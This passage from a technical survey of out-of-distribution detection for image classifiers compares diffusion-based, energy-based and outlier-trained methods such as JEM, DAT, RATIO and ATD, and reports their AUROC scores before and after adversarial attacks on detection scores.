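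Chen and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a small test on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. The likelihood separated blurred and noisy images from clean ones but did poorly on images with fog or frost.

### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, use reconstruction error instead of likelihood. They add noise to an image, have the model remove it, and compare the result with the original. The model can restore almost any image when there is very little noise, and generates a new one when there is so much that nothing of the input survives. The useful levels lie in between and differ between datasets, so the method makes 100 reconstructions from different noise levels and averages their errors, after scaling each error by its usual range on in-distribution images.

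AUROC was 0.979 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and 0.990 for faces against CIFAR-10, but only 0.685 for CIFAR-10 against faces. Mirrored CIFAR-10 photographs were indistinguishable from the originals (0.505), but this matters little because mirroring doesn't change what a photograph shows. On six kinds of medical scan, AUROC was at least 0.993, though telling a hand X-ray from a head CT is much easier than recognizing an unusual head CT.

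The good result on house numbers depends on how the method compares two images. Pixel differences alone gave 0.402. A second measure, the distance between the features that AlexNet computes for the two images, gave 0.985 on its own. As with energy-based models, much of the performance comes from features learned from labels.

One hundred reconstructions take 5,050 network evaluations. Using 25 reduces this to 1,225 and lowers the average AUROC by only 0.006. Graham and colleagues consider the method suitable for medical imaging, where a delay of minutes may be acceptable, and less suitable for self-driving cars.

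### Measuring the path from image to noise

A diffusion model also defines a deterministic path along which an image turns into noise. DiffPath, the method of Heng and colleagues, measures how fast the image changes along this path and how sharply the path bends, using only ten network evaluations. It sums the first, second and third powers of both quantities, which gives six numbers per image, and rejects an image if its six numbers are unusual for the in-distribution set. This version scored 0.994 at separating photographs from their colour negatives, while an earlier version that used one number did no better than chance (0.500).

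The model does not have to be trained on the in-distribution images, because it maps even unfamiliar images most of the way to noise. The noise test of Bomatter and colleagues relies on continuous flows failing to do this for unfamiliar images.

Heng and colleagues ran several diffusion scores on the same pairs. MSMA, an older method, measures the gradient of the log density at several noise levels. The in-distribution set comes first in each column.

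| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, faces | House numbers, CIFAR-10 | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | 0.091 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.990 | 1,000 |
| Bound corrected by file size | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.080 | 1,000 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.390 | 0.536 | 0.659 | 0.951 | 350 |
| Filling in masked parts | 0.992 | 0.604 | 0.557 | 0.919 | 10,000 |
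| MSMA | 0.957 | 0.615 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 10 |
| DiffPath, trained on ImageNet | 0.856 | 0.580 | 0.502 | 0.943 | 10 |
| DiffPath, trained on faces | 0.910 | 0.590 | 0.897 | 0.939 | 10 |

The reconstruction method scores 0.390 on house numbers in Heng and colleagues' test and 0.979 in Graham and colleagues' own test. Heng and colleagues do not explain the gap, but their score is close to what Graham and colleagues got from pixel differences alone.

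DiffPath's AUROC of 0.897 on faces is less impressive because that model was trained on those faces. The ImageNet version, which was trained on neither collection, first scored 0.999, but only because enlarging the small CIFAR-10 images blurred them while the faces stayed sharp. After Heng and colleagues gave both sets the same blur, its AUROC fell to 0.502, no better than guessing. Other published results that compare collections with different image sizes may contain the same error.

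No score in the table exceeds 0.615 on CIFAR-100, where an ordinary classifier's confidence reached a score of 0.85 in Grathwohl and colleagues' test. Most of these diffusion models were trained without labels, so their training gave no signal about which differences between photographs matter.

Newer methods mainly change what they measure or reduce computation. *SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) combines the size of the log-density gradient with a measure of curvature and needs about a tenth of the evaluations of earlier methods. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) estimates density over learned features instead of pixels. Because a model may reconstruct foreign images as well as familiar ones, or even better, *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) adds a second score based on how sensitive the network's internal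 features are. It reports an average AUROC about six points above the strongest alternatives. According to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), no single score seems to work everywhere yet.

### Attacking the rejection score

Graham and colleagues, Goodier and Campbell, and Heng and colleagues all tested on fixed collections of images, without an adversary trying to defeat the rejection score. Attacks on a diffusion model's rejection score are also hard to find in work from 2025 and 2026. Researchers have measured how robust the classifier's labels are, but apparently not its rejections.

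The closest experiment is in the 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues. One of their attacks tries to cause a wrong label while keeping the model's error low, much like the density penalty that Fetaya and colleagues used against flows. Accuracy under this attack was 77.5%, slightly higher than under the standard attack. But the attack started from real photographs, the classifier has no rejection rule, and a similar attack missed most of the failures in the CIFAR-10 flows.

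The Robust Diffusion Classifier first lowers an image's error with five steps of gradient descent, staying within 8/255 of the original. An attacker could use the same procedure to push a foreign image past a density threshold. Testing this on house numbers or noise would take little compute and would show how many images pass. DiffPath might be even easier to defeat, because an attacker would only have to match six numbers.

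## Do energy-based classifiers stay unsure about nonsense when attacked?

The best-known evidence that energy-based classifiers stay unsure about nonsense comes from a small experiment with JEM. Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and changed the pixels until each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers gave p(car|x) above 0.9, the same kind of search that Schott and colleagues had run on digits. The ordinary network passed 0.9 on images that still looked like unstructured noise. A ResNet trained adversarially against L2 perturbations of up to 0.5 passed it on images with some structure, but nothing realistic. JEM's images showed visible parts of cars. Grathwohl and colleagues concluded that JEM does not confidently classify nonsensical images.

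JEM was also more than 90% confident in every image Grathwohl and colleagues show, so the conclusion depends entirely on how the images look. The evidence is one figure with a few pictures for one class. They do not report how many searches reached 90% confidence. They also do not give the energies of the resulting images, so readers cannot tell whether a density threshold would have rejected those images.

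"Car" may also have been an unusually favourable choice. JEM's oldest sampling chains and its 100 highest-density samples almost always looked like cars, which suggests that training had shaped the route from static to cars especially thoroughly. Young chains, only a few steps from static, almost always looked like frogs. If JEM confidently labels static "frog", a search for "frog" could succeed immediately on plain noise, while a search for "car" would first have to change the image a great deal. This is a conjecture because nobody has published searches for the other nine classes, but it would fit JEM's poor confidence score on unaltered static (an AUROC of 0.41).

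The search also resembles the sampler that trained the model. Both start from noise and repeatedly follow gradients of the same logits. A Langevin step moves the image along

p(1|x) ∇f₁ + … + p(K|x) ∇f_K,

the average of the logit gradients weighted by class probability, plus a little noise. The search for a car moves along ∇f_car minus that average. The two directions differ, but both depend on ∇f_car, and training had already raised the energy of many unrealistic images that this gradient leads to. A search from a smooth pattern, or one that does not use gradients, would have been a more independent test.

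Grathwohl and colleagues did run gradient-free attacks, but on perturbed photographs. They attacked 300 test images with the boundary attack and a brute-force pointwise attack, starting from real photographs of another class because random starting points often failed against JEM. PGD, a gradient-based attack, did better than either, which suggests that JEM's gradients did not make its mistakes near real images harder to find. Running one or ten Langevin steps on perturbed photographs that JEM had misclassified often restored the correct label. None of these tests used inputs with no correct label. Moving those inputs towards lower energy may do harm, since Knopov found that 20 such steps made OOD detection worse.

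### Measuring JEM's confidence under attack

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, included JEM in their comparison for RATIO, their own training method. They measured how well JEM's confidence separated CIFAR-10 photographs from several OOD collections. The average AUROC was 0.750, but it fell to 0.146 when they perturbed the OOD inputs to raise JEM's confidence.

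*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints the JEM results for three of the collections next to results for an adversarially trained network. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after the attack.

| Classifier | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 0.876 → 0.192 | 0.893 → 0.073 | 0.118 → 0.025 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.876 → 0.636 | 0.963 → 0.831 | 0.850 → 0.790 |

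JEM does well on unaltered house numbers, but after the attack it is more confident in the house number than in a CIFAR-10 photograph in 93% of pairs. The adversarially trained network performs much better under attack. A different network, also trained on L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, produced the less realistic "cars" in the distal test. So a model can produce more realistic distal images and still be much easier to fool with perturbations of a given OOD image.

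The result for noise is the most damaging. Before any attack, JEM is more confident in static than in a photograph in 88% of pairs. Grathwohl and colleagues' own figure of 0.41 corresponds to 59% of pairs, which is better but still worse than chance. The claim that JEM stays unsure about nonsense is therefore wrong for the simplest kind of nonsense, at least when confidence is the measure.

JEM's density score, by contrast, separated unaltered static from photographs perfectly. Together, the two scores suggest that training raised the energy of static by lowering all its logits but left wide gaps between them, which the JEM loss allows. A system that rejects inputs based on energy would then reject unaltered static. None of the figures above measures how such a system performs under attack, and the energy formula gives some reason to expect it to be vulnerable.

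### How an attack on the label lowers the energy

The energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, so its derivative with respect to the logit fₖ is −p(k|x). Raising any logit therefore lowers the energy, most strongly for the class that is already most probable. An attacker who wants a confident label needs the target logit to be much larger than the rest, and raising it also lowers the energy.

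Suppose a noise image gives all ten classes a logit of 0, and the attacker needs a gap of 8.

| Change to the logits | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | −2.3 |
| Raise the target by 8 | 0.997 | −8.0 |
| Lower the other nine by 8 | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Raise the target by 7.2 and lower the others by 0.8 | 0.997 | −7.2 |

If the system accepts energies of −5 or less, it rejects the original image and the third row but accepts the second and fourth. The fourth row shows what gradient ascent on log p(t|x) would do if it could change each logit independently, because from this starting point it raises the target logit nine times as fast as it lowers each of the others. In a real network, the logits depend on shared weights, so the actual path may differ. Still, an attack that isn't designed to pass the energy threshold may well pass it anyway.

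An attacker who knows about the threshold can do better. The sum inside the logarithm always includes the target class, so

E(x) ≤ −f_t(x).

Once the target logit f_t exceeds 5, the energy must be below −5, whatever the other logits are, so the attacker can maximise f_t and check the confidence at the end. In a JEM, one large logit can both pass the density check and produce the target label, whereas in a flow classifier these are at least partly separate tasks. The JEM's defence therefore depends on whether training has stopped the model from assigning large logits to nonsense images.

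Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, observed the effect in an ordinary classifier, though on perturbed photographs. They trained a small ResNet on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and ran untargeted PGD, which accepts any wrong label, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. After 40 steps, the perturbed images had much lower energies than the originals, and therefore higher density under the distribution implied by the network. The two energy distributions barely overlapped. The energy kept falling as they added steps, even after accuracy reached zero.

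An OOD detector that rejects high-energy inputs would accept all such images. Beadini and Masi instead flagged images whose energy was suspiciously low. With a single threshold, this caught 98.4% of PGD-perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs and wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean ones. It caught 85.5% of those perturbed with APGD, a more reliable variant of PGD.

They then defeated their own detector with a new attack, High-Energy PGD, which maximises the cross-entropy loss plus 1.2 times the energy. Accuracy still fell to zero, though over slightly more steps, and the energies of perturbed and clean images now largely overlapped.

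The formula shows why this works. For an image with correct label y, the cross-entropy loss is

−log p(y|x) = E(x) × (−1) + E(x, y), with E(x, y) = −f_y(x).

Adding 1.2 E(x) to the attack's objective gives −f_y(x) + 0.2 E(x). The original objective increases as the energy falls, but this one increases slightly as the energy rises, so the modified attack mostly pushes the correct logit down instead of pushing a wrong one far up. Energy also does not depend on which class has which logit. If a cat photograph has logits of 10 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for horse, an attack that swaps the first two changes the label to "dog" without changing the energy. A two-sided energy threshold therefore cannot detect the swap.

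Beadini and Masi did not test a JEM or attacks that start from nonsense. Unlike ordinary classifier training, JEM training raises the energy of unrealistic images that its sampler finds, so the effect could be weaker in a JEM. An attacker starting from static would also have to lower an energy that starts too high, and the obvious way to do that is to raise one logit.

### Two energies that move in opposite directions

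The more recent *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It compares the energies of clean, attacked and generated CIFAR-10 images and describes attacked images as lying in high-energy regions. The table gives the average energy difference between a photograph and its attacked version, along with accuracy under PGD. SADA-JEM is a later JEM trained to have a smoother energy surface, and EB-JDAT is Jiang and colleagues' method.

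| Training | Energy difference | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 66.12% |

(A second table in the paper gives EB-JDAT's 66.12% as its accuracy under AutoAttack, the stronger set of attacks, and 68.76% as its accuracy under PGD. The introduction gives 68.76% for AutoAttack.)

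The two papers seem to contradict each other only because they measure different energies. Beadini and Masi use E(x), the energy of the image alone. Jiang and colleagues plot E(x, y), the energy of the image with its correct label, and the differences in the table appear to use the same quantity. Suppose an attack changes the cat photograph's logits from 10, 2 and 0 to 5, 14 and 1. E(x, y) for the label "cat" rises from −10 to −5, while E(x) falls from −10 to −14. According to Yin and colleagues, 2024 work by Mirza and colleagues found the same pattern for untargeted attacks in general.

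A detector cannot use the rise in joint energy, because calculating it requires the correct label. At test time the system knows only the predicted label, "dog", and the joint energy with "dog" has fallen from −2 to −14. An OOD input has no correct label at all. The close match between the two columns of the table is also less informative than it looks, because an untargeted attack succeeds largely by lowering the correct logit, which is the same as raising this joint energy. We would therefore expect a small difference for a classifier that resists the attack.

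Jiang and colleagues also found that JEMs give generated and real images more similar energies than adversarially trained networks do. EB-JDAT is designed to bring the energies of real, generated and adversarial images closer together. It keeps JEM's density term and adds adversarial training. For each photograph, it uses five gradient steps to search for a nearby image with high joint energy, starting from a perturbation of 8/255. The weight update then lowers that image's energy towards the photograph's and trains the network to label the image correctly.

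This makes labels much more robust. On CIFAR-10, the best version classifies 90.39% of clean images correctly and 66.30% under AutoAttack, compared with 92.90% and 4.28% for the original JEM. But lowering the energy around each photograph only helps the system accept perturbed photographs of cats as cats. Raising the energy of house numbers or noise is still left to the same kind of Langevin sampling as before. The main experiments measure accuracy, robustness and image quality, so they do not show whether EB-JDAT rejects out-of-distribution inputs any better than JEM.

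### Training against the energy search

Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), the method of Yin and colleagues, deals with this problem more directly. It replaces JEM's Langevin sampling with a search that resembles an adaptive attack on the energy threshold. Each training update has two parts. The first is ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs labelled photographs and trains the network to keep their labels. The second works as follows:

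1. Take an image from an outside collection (80 Million Tiny Images for the CIFAR networks) and pick a random target class.
2. Raise the logit of that class by gradient ascent for up to T steps of fixed length, with no limit on the total distance.
3. Train the network to tell the result from a real photograph, using D(x) = 1/[1 + exp(E(x))] as the probability that x is real.

Step 2 searches for inputs with a large target logit, which gives them low energy and usually a confident label. Step 3 then raises the energy of those inputs.

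The third step also limits the huge gradients that make JEM training diverge. The loss multiplies the energy gradient of each found image by D(x), which is 0.5 at an energy of 0 and 0.007 at an energy of 5, so an image that the network already rejects hardly affects the update. Yin and colleagues trained five networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and none diverged.

That stability lets DAT work on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, while earlier JEMs rarely went beyond 32 × 32. The most accurate model, a modern convolutional network with 198 million weights, classifies 75.78% of clean images correctly and 56.40% under AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 3.0. It generates images about as well as some good dedicated generators. Training starts from an existing adversarially trained classifier, and the additional training on ImageNet takes about one pass over the data.

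### A flat energy over everything familiar

DAT does not learn a density, even in theory. Yin and colleagues analyse an ideal case with unlimited data, a network that can represent any function, and a search that always finds the lowest-energy image. If some real images had lower energy than others, the search would keep finding them and training would raise their energy. Training therefore ends with an energy of exactly 0 for every image the data source can produce (the support of the data). No image outside the support can have a lower energy.

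Giving up the density has advantages for rejection. A constant energy cannot rank simple photographs above complex ones or score simple foreign images better than the training data, as Glow does with house numbers. The result also does not depend on how the pixels are stored. Le Lan and Dinh objected that an invertible change of coordinates alters every density, but such a change does not alter which images are possible.

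The disadvantage is that "possible" may include too much. A photograph that the source produces once in a billion images gets the same energy as the most common one. If real photographs contain even slight Gaussian noise, every image is possible in principle, so the ideal energy is 0 everywhere and the threshold rejects nothing.

Even when the support is small, the theory does not guarantee that foreign images will fail the test. The proof shows that energy outside the support is at least 0, but not that it is strictly greater, so some foreign images may have an energy of exactly 0, the same as the photographs.

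The theory constrains confidence even less. Suppose a foreign image has logits of −5 for cat and −50 for dog. Its energy is 5, which satisfies the theory and would lead an energy threshold to reject it, but the network is still practically certain that the image shows a cat. The ideal solution therefore does not make the network unsure about nonsense, and at best lets a separate energy check catch it.

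Yin and colleagues suggest rejecting inputs based on their lowest joint energy, −max fₖ(x), which treats ambiguous images differently from E(x). For a real image that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, the ideal logits of those two classes are both log 0.5, or −0.69. The energy E(x) is 0, as for any other real image, but the lowest joint energy is 0.69. A strict threshold on the lowest joint energy would reject the ambiguous digit along with out-of-distribution inputs, while E(x) would distinguish them.

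The search used in real training is also much more limited than the ideal one. For CIFAR-10, the standard version takes at most 40 steps of length 0.1 from an outside image, so it stays within an L2 distance of 4 from that image. A low-energy region farther than that from every starting image could remain after training.

### DAT's scores under attack

Yin and colleagues tested OOD detection before and after attacks on 1,024 foreign images per collection, attacking confidence and energy separately. The attacks could change each image by an L2 distance of at most 1.0 for the CIFAR networks, an average of 4.6 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, and 3.0 for the ImageNet network. The ImageNet network is a ResNet-50 that takes 224 × 224 pixel images, not the large model described above. The foreign photographs come from CIFAR-100 in the first two rows and from CIFAR-10 in the others.

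| Training set and score | Photographs | House numbers | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, confidence | 0.871 → 0.648 | 0.961 → 0.833 | 0.892 → 0.826 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 0.848 → 0.665 | 0.801 → 0.605 | 1.000 → 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100, confidence | 0.703 → 0.515 | 0.827 → 0.582 | 0.402 → 0.228 |
| ImageNet, confidence | 0.660 → 0.487 | 0.881 → 0.775 | 0.690 → 0.627 |

Energy scores on noise are the best quantitative evidence that an energy-based classifier can reject nonsense under attack. Even after the attack has lowered the energy as far as it can within the limit, the score separates photographs from noise almost perfectly. On house numbers, however, the energy score under attack is only moderately better than guessing, and confidence does much better.

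Most of the robustness in the confidence scores seems to come from ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network without the energy term scored 0.636 on attacked photographs and 0.831 on attacked house numbers, almost the same as DAT. On ImageNet, the version without the energy term did better than DAT in every comparison, with attacked scores of 0.530, 0.809 and 0.838. RATIO, which explicitly penalises confidence on outside images, beat DAT in all three CIFAR-10 comparisons. Yin and colleagues attribute that gap to DAT's training objective, which targets good image generation rather than low confidence.

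The CIFAR-100 network assigns higher confidence to static than to a photograph in 60% of pairs before any attack, and in 77% after. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used the same heavy augmentation, which distorts images and masks out patches, for both parts of training. This raised the score on noise under attack from 0.826 to 0.925 but barely changed the scores on photographs and house numbers. They report energy scores only for CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether using energy instead of confidence would have fixed the CIFAR-100 network's problem with noise.

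The attacks on confidence may also have been weaker than possible. They maximise the cross-entropy between the network's output and an even spread over the classes, which is not quite the same as maximising confidence. With ten classes, an output of 0.55 and 0.45 for two of them and one in a million for each of the rest gives a loss of 11.2. An output of 0.99 for one class, with the rest shared equally, gives only 6.1. Maximising this loss therefore favours the first output, although the second is far more confident. The true worst-case scores for confidence could therefore be lower than those in the table. The energy attack does not have this problem because it optimises the score itself.

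Tests with small perturbations of static also don't show where a search ends when nothing limits its distance, the question raised by JEM's distal test. DAT's image generation offers some indirect evidence. Yin and colleagues generate a CIFAR-10 image of a chosen class by starting from an outside image and taking 33 steps of length 0.2 that raise the class's logit. This is close to a distal search, and they ran it 50,000 times. They compared the results with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two collections of images are in the features of a standard network. Lower values mean the collections are closer. DAT scored 9.12 and the adversarially trained network 28.41, so raising a logit produces more realistic images in DAT than in the adversarially trained network.

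FID measures a whole collection of images, so the score could be good even if a small share of them were nonsense that the classifier labelled confidently. Yin and colleagues also chose the number of steps that gave the best images, whereas an attacker could continue for hundreds more. They trained another version without outside images, starting its training searches from noise, as a distal attack does. This version reached an FID of 11.98 with similar accuracy and robustness. Its starting point makes it the natural candidate for a full distal test, but the published results for it cover only classification and image quality.

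## Can low confidence on foreign inputs be trained in or guaranteed?

Neither JEM nor DAT has a term in its loss that directly penalises confidence on foreign inputs. Other methods add such a term, using sample outliers, and a few also prove an upper limit on confidence. Each proof covers only part of the input space, and all of these methods depend on the outliers they train on.

### Uniform predictions on sample outliers

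Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, adds one term to ordinary cross-entropy. For each outlier x, it penalises

U(x) = −(1/K) [log p(1|x) + … + log p(K|x)],

the cross-entropy between an even spread over the K classes and the network's output. With ten classes, U is lowest at log 10 = 2.30, when every class gets 0.1. An outlier with a confidence of 0.91 and 0.01 for each other class has a U of 4.15. If the logits can move freely, one gradient step lowers the top logit in proportion to 0.91 − 0.1 = 0.81 and raises each of the other nine in proportion to 0.09.

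The method works well on unaltered images. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers. AUROC rose from 0.873 to 0.953 against CIFAR-100 photographs and from 0.958 to 0.988 against house numbers. Test error was 4.7%, compared with 5.6% for ordinary training.

But the loss penalises confidence only at the outliers themselves. The Outlier Exposure network had an AUROC of 0.988 on unaltered uniform noise. When Meinke and Hein searched a small region around each of 200 noise images, they found in every region an image on which the network was more confident than on the median CIFAR-10 photograph.

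### Training at the worst point near each outlier

Hein and colleagues' own remedy for overconfidence, Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training (ACET), searches a ball around each outlier for a confident point and penalises the network there. RATIO, the method from *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, combines this with ordinary adversarial training on labelled images. Its loss is

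average over labelled images of [max of −log p(y|z) over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε_in]
+ λ × average over outliers of [max of U(z) over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε_out].

The first search is for a nearby image that the network mislabels, and the second is for a nearby image on which its output is far from uniform. The weight λ represents how common outliers are, relative to familiar images, when the network is in use. For the CIFAR networks, the outliers again came from 80 Million Tiny Images, and the searches were limited to an L2 radius of 1 around each outlier and 0.25 or 0.5 around each labelled image.

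As with the attacks on DAT, maximising U does not quite find the most confident point. Augustin and colleagues found the logarithm of the confidence harder to optimise during training, and they note that an output spread evenly across the classes minimises both losses. In their tests, they maximise confidence itself.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. The attack on accuracy has an L2 limit of 0.5, and the attack on foreign images has a limit of 1. AUROCs are averages over several foreign collections.

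| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AUROC | Adversarial AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0% | 0.942 | 0.016 |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.4% | 0% | 0.965 | 0.087 |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 0.947 | 0.819 |
| Adversarial, radius 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 0.889 | 0.574 |
| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 0.950 | 0.843 |
| RATIO, radius 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 0.956 | 0.836 |

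RATIO's adversarial AUROC is far above JEM's 0.146, and with the smaller radius it loses less than three points of accuracy. Training on outliers also made the labels more robust. ACET, which never trains on perturbed photographs of known classes, still has 52.3% accuracy under attack. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training on outliers leads the network to ignore features unrelated to any class, and that the extra images reduce overfitting.

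The labelled half of the loss also helped stabilise training. ACET failed on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 because its inner search stopped finding confident points partway through training, so the ACET row comes from a smaller ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, ACET failed even with the smaller network, while RATIO trained stably on both datasets.

How well RATIO works depends on how different the outliers are from the familiar images. For a classifier of house numbers, the adversarial AUROC was 0.975, and Augustin and colleagues think the task was easier because the outlier photographs look nothing like house numbers. For CIFAR-100, it was only 0.545, and accuracy fell from 81.5% to 74.4%. These figures come from searches at the radius used in training, so a wider search could lower them.

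### Detectors trained against perturbed outliers

An energy-based model can also train on perturbed outliers without using confidence. *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022) does this with AT-EBM, which uses no class labels and has a single output f(x) that serves as minus the energy. A search perturbs outliers to raise this output, and the network then learns to tell the results from real images. During training on CIFAR-10, the number of search steps grows from 0 to 25. Yin and colleagues later reused this way of training the energy in DAT.

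A two-dimensional experiment in the 2022 paper shows why the choice of outliers matters. The real data form a cluster in the middle of a square. When the outliers covered the whole square, training removed all the false peaks of f outside the cluster. When the outliers started only in the bottom left corner, some false peaks survived because no search reached them. The searches add no noise, so they cannot jump between peaks and need varied starting points to reach them all.

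Outliers that are too easy to recognise cause a different failure. When Yin, Li and Rohde trained on photographs of faces, the detector reached 100% accuracy within a few hundred updates, apparently by relying on a few low-level features. Its gradients then no longer led the outliers towards anything like a face, and the outliers barely moved. A penalty on the size of the gradient fixed this.

The next table compares AT-EBM with two classifiers on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after an attack with an L2 limit of 1 on the foreign images.

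| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | House numbers | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 0.914 → 0.027 | 0.898 → 0.015 | 0.994 → 0.006 | 0.995 → 0.431 |
| RATIO | 0.916 → 0.730 | 0.913 → 0.735 | 0.965 → 0.813 | 0.999 → 0.998 |
| AT-EBM | 0.883 → 0.703 | 0.897 → 0.712 | 0.930 → 0.816 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

AT-EBM nearly matches RATIO without any labels. Both handle attacked noise almost perfectly but are much weaker on photographs, so RATIO's averages partly reflect easy cases. However, AT-EBM does not classify, so it would have to run alongside a classifier, which might still be very confident in the inputs that AT-EBM rejects.

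The ten class networks in Yin's CIFAR-10 classifier are detectors of the same kind. Detector k learns to separate images of class k from perturbed images of the other nine classes, and the classifier picks the class whose detector has the highest output. Together, the ten networks are about as large as the single adversarially trained softmax network they are compared with.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack (L2 up to 0.5) |
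|---|---|---|
| Ten detectors | 88.12% | 72.27% |
| Softmax network | 90.83% | 70.17% |

The detectors' advantage grows with larger perturbations. But the two-point lead is weak evidence, because the paper is a single-author preprint and Yin used the test set to decide when to stop training. The comparison also measures only whether the predicted labels stay correct under attack. In principle, all ten detectors can give low outputs at once, which would let the system reject an image, but their training included no images from outside CIFAR-10. Yin's attack raises the output of each wrong detector in turn and keeps the best result. Starting the same attack from noise or an image of a house number would test rejection directly.

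### Attacking familiar and foreign images together

The attacks on RATIO and AT-EBM changed only the foreign images. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also perturbed familiar images to make them look foreign, which is a much harsher test. Suppose familiar images score three points higher than foreign ones, and an attack can shift any image's score by two. Attacking only the foreign images leaves the familiar ones one point ahead, but attacking both puts them one point behind.

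They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 and averaged AUROC over eight foreign collections. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results:

| Method | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Foreign images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ALOE, confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
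| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

HAT is a form of adversarial training that loses less accuracy on clean images, and OpenMax is a score that recalibrates the logits. Every earlier method in the comparison scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance, when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked. Several stayed above 0.5 when only one kind was attacked.

ALOE uses the same loss as RATIO but limits the change to each pixel value instead of the L2 distance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not test RATIO, and their results do not contradict its 0.843. Changes of 8/255 per pixel value can go well beyond the L2 radius of 1 used in RATIO's tests, which also did not alter the familiar images.

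Some earlier evaluations made defences look stronger than they were because they attacked the label instead of the detection score. OSAD, another defence in the comparison, kept an AUROC of 0.813 when the attack targeted the label, but this fell to 0.544 when the attack targeted the detection score.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), which runs a small detector on the features of a network already trained with HAT. The detector learns to separate perturbed familiar images from perturbed outliers, which are photographs of food. It also learns to reject artificial features from a generator trained to fool it. These features are meant to cover kinds of outlier that the food photographs miss. The generator produces features instead of images because features have far fewer dimensions.

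The robust features matter most. Replacing them with features from an ordinary network lowered the AUROC under attack on both sides from 0.693 to 0.029. Keeping the HAT features but leaving perturbed images out of the detector's own training lowered it to 0.511. On CIFAR-100, the full method reached 0.877 without an attack and 0.553 with both sides attacked, only slightly better than guessing.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ATD with 100 gradient steps and one restart. Attacks transferred from other models did much less damage than these direct attacks, which is some evidence against gradient masking. None of the eight foreign datasets contains noise or other nonsense inputs. Like AT-EBM, ATD rejects an input without lowering the classifier's confidence in it.

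### Certified Certain Uncertainty

None of these searches rules out a worse input. Meinke and Hein's method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), gives an upper bound. It assumes that an input comes either from the training distribution ("in") or from an outlier distribution ("out"), and that an outlier is equally likely to get any of the K labels. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y|x) = [p(y|x, in) p(x|in) p(in) + (1/K) p(x|out) p(out)] / [p(x|in) p(in) + p(x|out) p(out)],

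where p(y|x, in) is the output of an ordinary network. Let r be the ratio of the two weighted densities,

r = p(x|in) p(in) / [p(x|out) p(out)].

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p(x|out) p(out) gives

p(y|x) = [r p(y|x, in) + 1/K] / (r + 1) ≤ (r + 1/K) / (r + 1),

because p(y|x, in) is at most 1. With ten classes and r = 0.01, the bound is 0.11/1.01, or about 0.11, even if the network itself is 100% confident. At r = 1 it is 0.55, and at r = 100 it is 0.99, which is no real restriction. The label never changes, since every class receives the same addition. The offset η in the ABS digit classifier works in much the same way, but with a constant in place of the outlier density.

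The formula also corrects the two-Gaussian classifier's confidence at x = 10, which was 0.999999998. Suppose the outlier density is a Gaussian centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and outliers are as common as familiar inputs. At x = 10, r is then about 10⁻¹⁶, and the confidence falls to 0.5, the minimum for two classes. The confidence also falls at x = 1, where the classifier is supposed to work. There r is 2.3, and the confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.77.

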